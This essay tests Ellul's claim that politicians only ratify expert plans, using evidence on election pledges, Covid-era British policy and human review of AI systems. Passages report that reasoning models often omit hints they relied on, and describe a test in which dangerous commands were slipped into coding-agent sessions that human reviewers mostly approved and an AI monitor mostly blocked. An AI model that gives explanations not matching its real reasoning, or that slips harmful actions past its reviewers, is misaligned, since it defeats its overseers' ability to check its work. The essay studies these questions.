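A president advised by a more accurate model has a strong reason to approve whatever it recommends. Suppose the model gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the president gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions, and the model will be right on 19 of them and the president on 4. If she always approves the model's answer, she will get 95 right, but if she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will get 80. Unless she can tell which four disagreements she is right about, she should approve everything, and her own opinion then has no effect on what happens. Reading the recommendations carefully wouldn't change this unless it helped her find those four.

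Altman's own example was chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a person choosing among a computer's suggested moves could play better than either alone. Altman said this lasted two or three months, after which the human only made things worse. It lasted years, because teams of people and computers were still beating the strongest computers in 2005, but he is right that the human eventually made the play worse.

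Chess is a poor model for a presidency, however, because the player and the program both play to win, and the rules define winning. My arithmetic-style questions are similar in that they have right and wrong answers.

Most of the president's choices have no agreed goal. If she wants to protect the valley and the model drafts a plan on the assumption that she wants cheap power, its 95 per cent record is no evidence that cheap power is the better goal. The pressure to defer is therefore strongest where people already agree on the result they want, and Ellul's argument is most convincing there too.

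Altman himself showed that people want more than accuracy. He told the bankers that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he wouldn't trust it with his medical fate without a human doctor involved. He didn't say what that doctor should do when she and ChatGPT disagree. A doctor who always defers to ChatGPT may still comfort the patient and take responsibility, but she doesn't control the treatment.

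Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues extend the argument beyond single decisions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people. A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it can't ignore them for long. If AI does most of this work, the state has less reason to listen to them, even if elections continue and no AI system ever seeks power. The effects would spread, because companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence the state, which could then protect those companies.

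In Ellul's account, ministers lose their choice of means, but voters can still punish them for failing. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens also lose the leverage that made their goals count. States that fund themselves with oil instead of taxes are the obvious comparison, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway has remained thoroughly democratic despite its large oil and gas revenues. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters and that dependence on citizens is not the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

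Recent writers who apply Ellul to AI have mostly asked larger questions than who approves a plan. Caraco's judgement that AI fits the definition of technique perfectly concerns what kind of thing AI is. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who draws on Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025), treats AI as the latest product of a system that is replacing nature and older ways of life, and he urges people to limit or refuse their own use of it. A household can follow that advice more easily than a ministry whose rivals already use AI. Comparing the ministry's AI planner directly with Ellul's technician helps show whether the ministry is in the position he described.

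### The technician and the AI planner

Ellul's technicians were specialists, which left politicians a role. Ellul describes a new "political technique" that claimed to combine all the others, as theology had done in the Middle Ages, but he thought it was only in its "first stammering stages". Meanwhile engineers quarrelled with generals and economists, and a minister could learn much from their disagreements. An AI system that drafts the transport plan, the defence plan and the budget can reconcile them before the minister sees them. She gets a more coherent programme, but she may never find out that the army and the treasury wanted different things. In the breadth of its work, the AI planner is closer to what Ellul feared than his technicians were.

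The speed of AI drafting supports both the case for ratification and the case for control. If a minister has ten hours a week for reading and receives ten plans, she can give each one an hour. If AI drafting raises the number to two hundred, she has three minutes for each. But speed also weakens Ellul's argument that parliament couldn't sensibly amend the French Plan. If a model can recalculate the whole plan in minutes, a deputy can propose moving money from motorways to schools and see before the vote what else would have to change.

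Outsiders lacked the facts they needed to question the people who ran Pierrelatte. An AI planner is opaque in a different way. Anyone with access to the model can question it at length, and it will explain the plan at whatever level they need, but its explanation may not describe how it reached its recommendation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models by adding hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. Newer models may do better or worse. A minister can still judge the stated reasons on their merits, which is all she could do with an engineer who had private motives.

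A good record doesn't remove the need for checks either. NIST recounts that the SEAC computer had worked for about ten years, apparently faultlessly, when one of its programmers discovered a wiring error that had been there from the start. A program written in a certain way would have failed, but nobody had written one. An AI planner might likewise do well on ordinary budgets for years and then fail in the first crisis.

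A second opinion on a plan now costs very little, because an official can have a rival company's model check it. In 1955 France would have needed another team of nuclear engineers to check the case for Pierrelatte, and most of the qualified people already worked for the programme. How much the second opinion helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10 out of 100 flawed plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one flawed plan gets past both. If the second model misses half of the plans that the first one missed, five get through, and if it misses all of them, ten do.

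Competition pushes institutions to adopt AI much as Ellul said it pushed states to adopt the most efficient methods. Altman told the conference that one customer had said "we don't continue to exist as a business" without AI, because no bank could compete with a new one that used AI throughout. Altman was selling the product, so his example calls for some caution. Even if the customer was right, pressure to draft with AI becomes pressure to approve the drafts unread only when checking them makes one bank slower than another. A regulator could relieve that pressure by requiring every bank to do the same checks, though this is harder to arrange between states.

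The largest difference between the French technicians and AI planners may be who trains them. The French state trained many of its senior engineers itself and could have changed what they learned. A few companies train the leading AI models, and most governments that use them have little say in how. The technicians also had lives outside their work. When France closed its border with Franco's Spain in 1946, economists and soldiers said this would do great harm. Ellul remarks that they might have approved of the closure "as men", even though they had to condemn it as technicians. An engineer with such doubts can resign or talk to a newspaper. A model's readiness to object comes from its training, so the company that trains it has some influence over which doubts a minister hears.

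Ellul denied that anyone controlled the process he described, and the comparison with AI fits his thesis least well on this point. If a company's training choices incline its model towards certain plans, the company has power over the minister's options, and a government could regulate it or buy from another. Ellul did allow that private interests could distort technique, and he even thought that only corruption could slow the growth of a purely technical state. But he was thinking of a technician who grants a favour, whereas a bias in a widely used model could affect thousands of decisions at once.

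Both cases depend on what people do when they use a planner, so comparing the two kinds of planner can't settle either one. The first factual question is whether approvers examine the plans and would notice one that violated their goals. Explanations and second opinions that are easy to get can't help an official who never asks for them. It also matters whether AI advice narrows the options, so that a minister who asks three models for ten plans each gets thirty versions of the same idea, or whether it turns up possibilities her own staff would have missed. The case for control also assumes that using the system leaves people's goals unchanged. If their goals do change, we need to know whether that is because they learned the consequences of pursuing their original goals or because they came to want whatever the system was good at providing.

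## Do elected governments do what their experts recommend?

Political scientists and economists have collected much evidence on how governments treat expert advice. Few of them set out to test Ellul's claim, but they can check two of its predictions. If serious questions leave ministers with only one defensible option, replacing the party in power should change little of importance, and governments should quickly adopt any method that works better than the old one.

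### Does it matter who governs?

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) took more than 20,000 specific pledges from party manifestos, covering 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, and checked whether the next government carried them out. Single-party governments in countries such as Britain and Sweden at least partly fulfilled roughly four in five pledges. Parties in coalitions fulfilled fewer, about half in Italy and Ireland, because they had to bargain with partners who had made different pledges.

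Ellul thought the public forgets each decision as soon as the next event arrives. Researchers report in a summary for the American Journal of Political Science (2017) that most citizens doubt that parties keep their promises, but that people can often tell whether a party kept a particular one.

A high rate of kept promises doesn't refute Ellul, however, because parties may promise only what experts have already called feasible. Dutch parties have come close to this since 1986. Before an election, most of them send their draft programmes to the CPB, the government's economic forecasting office, which calculates what each programme would do to employment and the deficit. A party can then drop whatever makes its figures look bad. If it wins and carries out the rest, it has kept its word, but technicians helped to decide what its word would be. (The programmes still differ a good deal on taxes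 and benefits, so the CPB evidently doesn't leave only one.)

Comparing winners with losers is more informative. In a hypothetical election, two parties each make 100 promises, and the ministries would carry out 50 from each list whoever won. The winner carries out those 50 and 30 more, or 80 per cent of its promises. The loser sees its own 50 carried out, plus 5 that the winner happens to like, or 55 per cent. Only the gap of 25 percentage points is due to the election. If Ellul were right about everything a government does, there would be no gap.

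Royed and colleagues found a significant gap between how often winning and losing parties' pledges were fulfilled. Part of it may come from parties that expected to lose and promised things they would never have to deliver. Ellul could also argue that only minor promises depend on who wins. A count of pledges can't rule this out, because it gives a new public holiday the same weight as a reform of the health service. The gap does show that elections change something, but not that they change important policies.

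Parties seem to matter less when researchers look at spending and similar measures. In 2001 Louis Imbeau, François Pétry and Moktar Lamari combined 693 estimates from 43 studies of whether governments of the left and the right adopt different policies. The average correlation was indistinguishable from zero, although some groups of studies showed an effect. This is probably the best statistical evidence for Ellul, and it fits his remark that a right-wing government has to accept the social security it inherits. Niklas Potrafke's 2017 survey of research on rich democracies found that left and right differed less over social spending after about 1990, but that right-wing governments still privatised and deregulated more.

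Parties may adopt the same policy for reasons other than technicians' advice. Competition for the median voter would make the correlation between party and policy just as low as a proof by economists that only one policy was feasible. Ellul's argument from international competition has more direct support. Governing parties keep fewer of their pledges in countries more exposed to economic globalisation, and the effect is strongest for parties of the left. That looks like a real loss of choice, though it comes more from investors and trading partners than from technicians' advice.

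### Do officials use what works?

Ellul expected an efficient method to spread almost by itself once somebody found it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural research to improve things like letters and reminders. The trials ran from 2015 to 2019 in 67 city departments. In a typical trial, a city sent a redesigned letter to a random group of residents and compared their responses with everyone else's. The cities later adopted the new version in 27 per cent of cases.

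How well a treatment had worked in its trial made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30 per cent of the treatments that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 per cent of those that appeared to make things worse. They adopted treatments with larger effects somewhat more often, but the difference could have been chance. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Departments kept about two-thirds of the changes to existing communications but only about one in eight of the new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for emails, which cost nothing extra to send, so they blame inertia rather than money. The researchers and practitioners they had asked to predict the results expected the evidence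 to influence cities more than it did.

These were small matters, and a city that sent a worse parking reminder was in no danger from its rivals, so Ellul could say that competition had no chance to work. But nearly everybody shares the aims involved, such as getting people to pay what they owe, so his argument should be at its strongest here. The study found that, for the most part, nobody got round to changing the letter, which is neither technical necessity nor political choice.

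Elected officials may respond better when someone brings the evidence to them. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini (2021) ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. This raised the probability that the municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points, a respectable effect for one briefing, but most of the mayors who weren't sending letters still didn't send them.

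The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, follows its experts much more often. It asks committees of outside specialists to vote on difficult cases, but it isn't bound by their votes. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's decisions matched 88 per cent of the committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97 per cent of the drugs that a committee supported, but refused only 67 per cent of those that a committee opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who studied 2008 to 2015, found that the agency disagreed with its committees 22 per cent of the time.

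Rates like these are weak evidence of who is in charge, since the agency might have made the same decisions without advice. The more serious problem is that the FDA's own staff are technicians. When they approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, after a committee had found the evidence inadequate, one group of experts overruled another and no politician needed to be involved.

Elected politicians occasionally overrule their experts. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency, which no health secretary had publicly done before, and Obama backed her. An elected government could thus refuse its experts' advice on a question that many voters considered moral. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. The outcome fits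 Ellul's thesis in that the experts' decision prevailed, though it did so because of a court order and not technical necessity.

Sager tested Habermas's three models by sending a written questionnaire about alcohol prevention to the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most adequate policies on paper, but cantons where scientists or politicians had a lot of influence got more done. Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and the comparison can't show that the balance of power caused the difference. If "adequate" means roughly what prevention specialists recommend, cantons dominated by specialist administrators would also be expected to score well. The variation among cantons matters more for Ellul's thesis than their ranking. They are about equally modern and face much the same problem, yet politicians had a large say in only some of them. If the thesis were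 a general law of technical societies, politicians' influence should have varied less.

### "Following the science"

The British response to Covid-19 is unusually well documented because a public inquiry questioned the ministers and scientists involved and read their notes. Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at half of the government's thirty press conferences, according to the inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Taken literally, the phrase would mean that ministers only ratified what their scientists recommended.

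The science came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, co-chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. It met 105 times in two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work.

Ministers didn't tell these scientists what the government was trying to achieve. Hallett found that the government had not clearly stated its objectives or its "red lines", the measures it would refuse to consider. According to openDemocracy, Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that ministers had never said what they would count as a successful, or even a "less worse", outcome. Robert Hoyle, a scientist advising the Welsh government, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. He gathered that it was "to reduce harm or harms", and he was never convinced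 that it got any clearer. Ellul's reformers wanted politicians to set the ends and leave the means to the experts, but in early 2020 British politicians hardly set the ends.

The scientists therefore had to guess, and they guessed that ministers would not accept a lockdown. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry, "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". As a result, his group spent too little time on them in early March. By then China had locked down Wuhan, and Italy was closing down. Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus* reported, weeks after the lockdown began, that the advisory committees hadn't studied a strict lockdown until mid-March. It suggested that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, might one day be blamed for failing to question his scientists' assumptions rather than for ignoring their advice.

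This is close to the reverse of what Ellul described. The experts dropped an option for a political reason, without calculating its effects, and ministers then announced that they were following the experts. Each side deferred to what it took to be the other's judgement. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's officials, who knew what their minister detested, the experts were guessing, and they guessed wrong, since the government imposed a lockdown before the end of the month.

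Advisers made other judgements that weren't strictly scientific. The inquiry concluded that the policy of containing the virus had failed by 12 March. The scientists hadn't advised abandoning it, partly because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. But Whitty also "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment" and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization, according to Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. Waiting may have been prudent, but a minister could reasonably have disagreed.

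SAGE narrowed the options further by reporting a consensus and leaving minority opinions out of its minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, complained that a single view gives policy-makers "an overly limited set of options" and so steers them towards one decision. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He said a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask the scientists which one to listen to, and would end up relying on one person's view instead of a view that many had tested. Ellul had said almost the same about ministers whose experts disagree, but as a complaint. Hallett thought the consensus method had worked on balance, but she wants future advisers to state how confident they are and to provide a range of options.

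Johnson would have found it hard to check the advice in any case. Vallance's private notes from 2020 describe him as "clearly bamboozled" by the data on schools and unable to grasp doubling times. Ministers often mistook scenarios, which show what might happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts, and they publicly justified the second lockdown with a set of worst-case scenarios.

Nobody could have calculated the single best policy, because the economic analysis was missing. SAGE's job didn't include the economy, and it had no economic counterpart. The Treasury produced no estimate of how a lockdown, or the lack of one, would affect jobs or output. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said that there were too many unknowns to model this meaningfully. In September the Treasury briefed the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown, which it called catastrophic,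 without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Better figures would have helped him, but he would still have had to judge how many job losses to accept to save a life.

By 23 March, when the first lockdown began, ministers probably had only one defensible option. Hallett rejects the criticism that they were wrong to impose it, and says that all four governments of the United Kingdom had clear and compelling advice to do so. She also says that lockdowns became inevitable only through those governments' own "acts and omissions". Waiting had removed the alternatives. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many, and one that waits two weeks faces sixteen times as many, so a measure that would have been enough at the start no longer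 is. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes about 23,000 deaths in England by July to acting a week late. That figure comes from a model, and such models mostly assume that people change their behaviour only when the rules change, so it could be far from the true number, though the general point about delay doesn't depend on it.

After that first spring, politicians repeatedly overruled their scientists. On 23 June Johnson announced that people could keep one metre apart, with precautions, instead of two. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023) records the inquiry's lawyer reminding him that the scientific advice had still been that two metres was better. The inquiry's summary describes several larger decisions from the same year.

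| Government | Advice in 2020 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | Lifting most restrictions in July is high-risk | Lifted most of them on 4 July |
| UK, for England | A short "circuit breaker" lockdown in early autumn | Refused, then a four-week lockdown from 5 November |
| Wales | Further restrictions needed, on 5 October | A two-week "firebreak" from 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | A six-week intervention | Four weeks, from 16 October |

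Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. The four governments had separate advisers, but all of them drew heavily on SAGE, so differences in scientific advice can't explain most of the differences in policy. In Denmark, by contrast, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen went further than her own health authority had recommended when she closed much of the country in March 2020.

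Johnson's refusal of the circuit breaker is the hardest of these decisions for Ellul to explain. According to the findings reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson repeatedly changed his mind in September and October and chose weaker measures, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work. On 20 September he had arranged to hear from dissenting scientists, including Sweden's state epidemiologist. In a YouGov poll in October, about two-thirds of the public supported a circuit breaker. Ellul was right, then, that public opinion tends to side with the technician, but Johnson held out against both for weeks. Hallett thinks he was wrong to, a criticism that assumes he had a choice.

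Johnson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that from late February he had seen that many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. A witness statement to the inquiry (2023) likewise describes him as the primary decision-maker, who heard each department's case and then made up his mind. Such testimony is a little convenient for the scientists and officials who might otherwise share the blame, and perhaps for Johnson, who could hardly have said that he let others govern. But the record of rejected advice supports it. However, the inquiry found that the Cabinet was often sidelined, so many ministers may well have ratified the prime minister's decisions that summer.

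Northern Ireland comes closest to Ellul's picture. Two officials in its health department, Michael McBride and Ian Young, largely controlled what scientific advice reached ministers outside the department. Those ministers didn't receive the minutes of the local advisory group, and Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for the SAGE papers either. Arlene Foster, the first minister, called following the science "something of a comfort blanket". The ministers still cut the proposed six weeks of restrictions to four.

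Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said that British ministers used the phrase "following the science" as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Vallance thought they sometimes wanted to hide behind the scientists. This supports Ellul's view that expert backing protects politicians from blame. But Ellul also thought ministers had less freedom than they believed, and a minister who chooses a policy and then credits the scientists is instead concealing the freedom he has.

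### Whose preferences count?

In *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and Since* (2016), a talk to the International Jacques Ellul Society, the American political theorist Langdon Winner said that recent political science had confirmed Ellul's warnings. His main evidence was the work of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which he said had shown that the preferences of Americans on low and middle incomes have no influence on policy.

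Gilens and Page's 2014 article covers 1,779 proposed changes in national policy that pollsters asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, at the ninetieth percentile of income. They also recorded which major interest groups were for or against it, and whether the government adopted it within four years. Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted whether the government adopted a change, but that effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the affluent and the interest groups. The government adopted roughly 18 per cent of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

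If Gilens and Page are right that policy responds to what rich people and business lobbies want, that's bad news for American democracy, but it doesn't help Ellul's argument about necessity. If only technical analysis could decide a policy, what rich people want would matter no more than what poor people want. If policy responds to preferences, someone could have chosen differently. Winner was mainly defending a broader idea of Ellul's, that political institutions have become closed to outside influence. The finding doesn't fit that idea very well either, because business lobbies are outside influences.

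Other political scientists have questioned the finding. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) pointed out that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government adopted, and argued that their method could understate the influence of ordinary people. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own. That is a fair point about influence, but their model is too noisy to show that ordinary people's influence is "zilch".

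Ellul's defenders could reply that affluent people are better educated on average and may simply agree with experts more often, on free trade for instance. Policy could then follow the experts while appearing to follow the rich. Gilens and Page didn't measure what experts recommended, so their data can't rule this out. In 2005, Page and Lawrence Jacobs had come closer to testing it by comparing American foreign policy with surveys of different groups of leaders. Business leaders seemed to have the most influence, followed by experts, with the general public far behind. Jacobs and Page warned that business might also be influencing the experts. Experts clearly had some influence, but a government that listens to business first has more than one reasonable option.

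### What is left of Ellul's claim

The claim fails as a general rule about serious decisions. Brexit is an even larger counterexample than the autumn of 2020. In April 2016 the Treasury estimated that if Britain left the European Union for a trade deal like Canada's, its economy would be 6.2 per cent smaller after fifteen years than if it stayed. Voters chose to leave two months later, and in January 2020 Johnson's government took the country out. Ellul would ask, as he usually did, whether the decision succeeded. Many economists think it didn't, but it was neither necessary nor ephemeral.

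Ellul's account of timing holds up much better. The ministers who signed the lockdown of March 2020 had very little choice left, and anyone who studied only that week would think his whole thesis was right. His observation that politicians like to have an expert's backing also holds up, even if he misread how some of them were using it.

It is harder to say how often politicians ratify expert advice without anyone noticing. The decisions on contraceptives, circuit breakers and Brexit are on record because somebody objected loudly, but decisions on which everyone agreed leave researchers much less evidence. Before mid-March 2020, British ministers weren't overruling anybody and didn't know they were missing an option. They found out only because other countries had tried it and the hospitals were filling. Most government decisions get neither a test like that nor an inquiry. Nobody has yet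 taken a random sample of them and counted how many had a second defensible option, so both Ellul's "most often" and any confident denial of it are guesses.

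## Do people judge AI recommendations before approving them?

Governments rarely record how closely a minister read a plan before signing it. The companies that make AI coding agents, which write and run programs on someone's behalf, know much more about their users because the software logs every approval. In its cautious setting, a coding agent asks permission before running any command that might do damage, much as a department waits for a signature. The people who give permission are mostly programmers rather than elected officials, but they approve machine proposals all day.

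### What programmers approve

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone can't show whether they read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A user who reads every request and judges perfectly approves 990, while one who reads none and refuses 30 at random approves 970, usually including nine or ten of the dangerous ones.

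The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

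Anthropic used these results to promote "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each command in the user's place. The second model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic had a product to sell, and the testers may have been unusually careless because none of their own projects were at risk. But many users have stopped reviewing commands in their real work too, and about 62 per cent have at some point turned off permission requests, either entirely or for a type of command. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, who then no longer approved each command. This probably makes their work safer, but it doesn't give them more say over what the agent builds.

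Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent shows them before it starts work, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe something the user is likely to have an opinion about. Rejecting a plan also causes little delay, since the agent can write another within minutes. Part of the difference may come from the kind of user who asks to see a plan, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejections were wise. Even so, the figure is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an AI system puts in front of them.

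The difficulty of refusing seems to matter elsewhere too. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer-service staff used an AI assistant's suggestions only 28.7 per cent of the time on average, though some always followed them and some never did. An employee who ignores a suggestion can type her own reply, whereas a programmer who refuses a command holds up the work. Romer and Rosenthal's voters also accepted more when their fallback was bad.

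Experience changes how people supervise an agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the rate of interruption nearly doubled but the agent still finished 91 per cent of its turns uninterrupted. Experienced users are also partly self-selected, since people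 who disliked the agent's work would have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

When users did interrupt, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent). Only 5 per cent of interruptions changed what the user was asking for.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), estimated that across about 400,000 coding sessions people made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. That is close to the division of labour that French reformers wanted for the Plan. But an AI model counted the decisions, and it gave trivial and crucial ones equal weight. It is also unclear how much a decision belongs to someone who picks from a list. When Claude Code paused on its own, it was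 most often to let the user choose between approaches it had proposed.

### Telling good plans from bad ones

Rejecting plans helps only if people reject the flawed ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as changing money, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them unchanged.

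The participants who couldn't edit said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. On average, 87 per cent trusted a sound plan and 87 per cent trusted a flawed one.

Some of the flaws did little harm. With an imperfect plan for paying off a credit card, the agent still completed the task about three times in four. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them and failed every time. At least 80 per cent of these participants had trusted that plan, and they could have spotted the mistake only by remembering from the tutorial how the agent read its plans.

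Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but the average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.65 on a five-point scale. Editing improved the currency plan a little and made all three good plans worse. The success rate for the alarm dropped from about 92 per cent to about 79. Counting edits alone would therefore have overstated how well these people controlled the agent.

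The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model that was already old at the time. Current models should make fewer mistakes in their plans, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The participants were also handling imaginary tasks on someone else's behalf, for a bonus of five pence per good plan, so they had little reason to care whether the tasks succeeded.

People with relevant training may judge AI recommendations better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to bias and better at trusting the algorithm only as far as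 it deserved.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions that can kill people, which could explain why they showed less of this bias. The academy also selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training made the difference.

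They also warn against the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. So a high rate of refusal is no better a sign of judgement than a high rate of approval.

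Older experiments found less automation bias than researchers had expected. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people assessed teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two, participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In the second, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

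Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had questioned the civil servants soon after a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government had resigned over it. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the lack of bias in 2021 may not have lasted.

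Dutch police officers were also selective when Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) gave them a mock system that recommended where to patrol. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who behave like this aren't ratifying the system's advice, because they decide by their own judgement, but they aren't learning from the system either.

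The Dutch studies and the figures from coding agents conflict less than they appear to, because they measure review under different conditions. A participant in an experiment considers a few cases with the contrary evidence on the same page, while a programmer may be looking at the sixtieth request of the day. An official who handles benefit claims works in conditions closer to the programmer's.

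### Handing over a personal decision

Most of these tasks have a right answer, unlike much of politics. Personal decisions are closer to political ones in this respect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a user might form false beliefs, or let the model make moral judgements or personal choices for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

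The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the model what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its text word for word, and came back for the next message. A few regretted it and said "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the riskier ones received more approval than average. Ellul thought that politicians don't miss the freedom they have lost, and the same seemed true of these users, at least at the time. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and that people sometimes have good reasons to do it. Their data come from private life, so they don't show how often ministers' advisers ask a model what position the minister should take. But they suggest that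 people are more willing to hand over a decision when nobody can tell them they got it wrong.

### AI drafts in government

Governments have so far announced more uses of AI than they have documented. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates created an office to use AI in writing and amending laws, and said it expected to legislate up to 70 per cent faster. The government said much more about speed than about who would check the drafts. The country's federal assembly is advisory, so officials would have to do any binding review.

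In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human remained legally in charge. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. In December prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders.

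In July 2025 the Washington Post described an AI tool that President Trump's cost-cutting team had built to find federal regulations to abolish. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One person reviewing them all over ten eight-hour working days would have had less than four and a half minutes for each. A department employee told the paper that the tool had made several errors. That employee had evidently checked some of its work, but the report doesn't establish how thoroughly anyone checked the rest.

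In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told staff that the rules didn't have to be perfect: "We want good enough." American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. This gives airlines and passenger groups a chance to find mistakes that a hurried official missed, if they have time to read the proposal.

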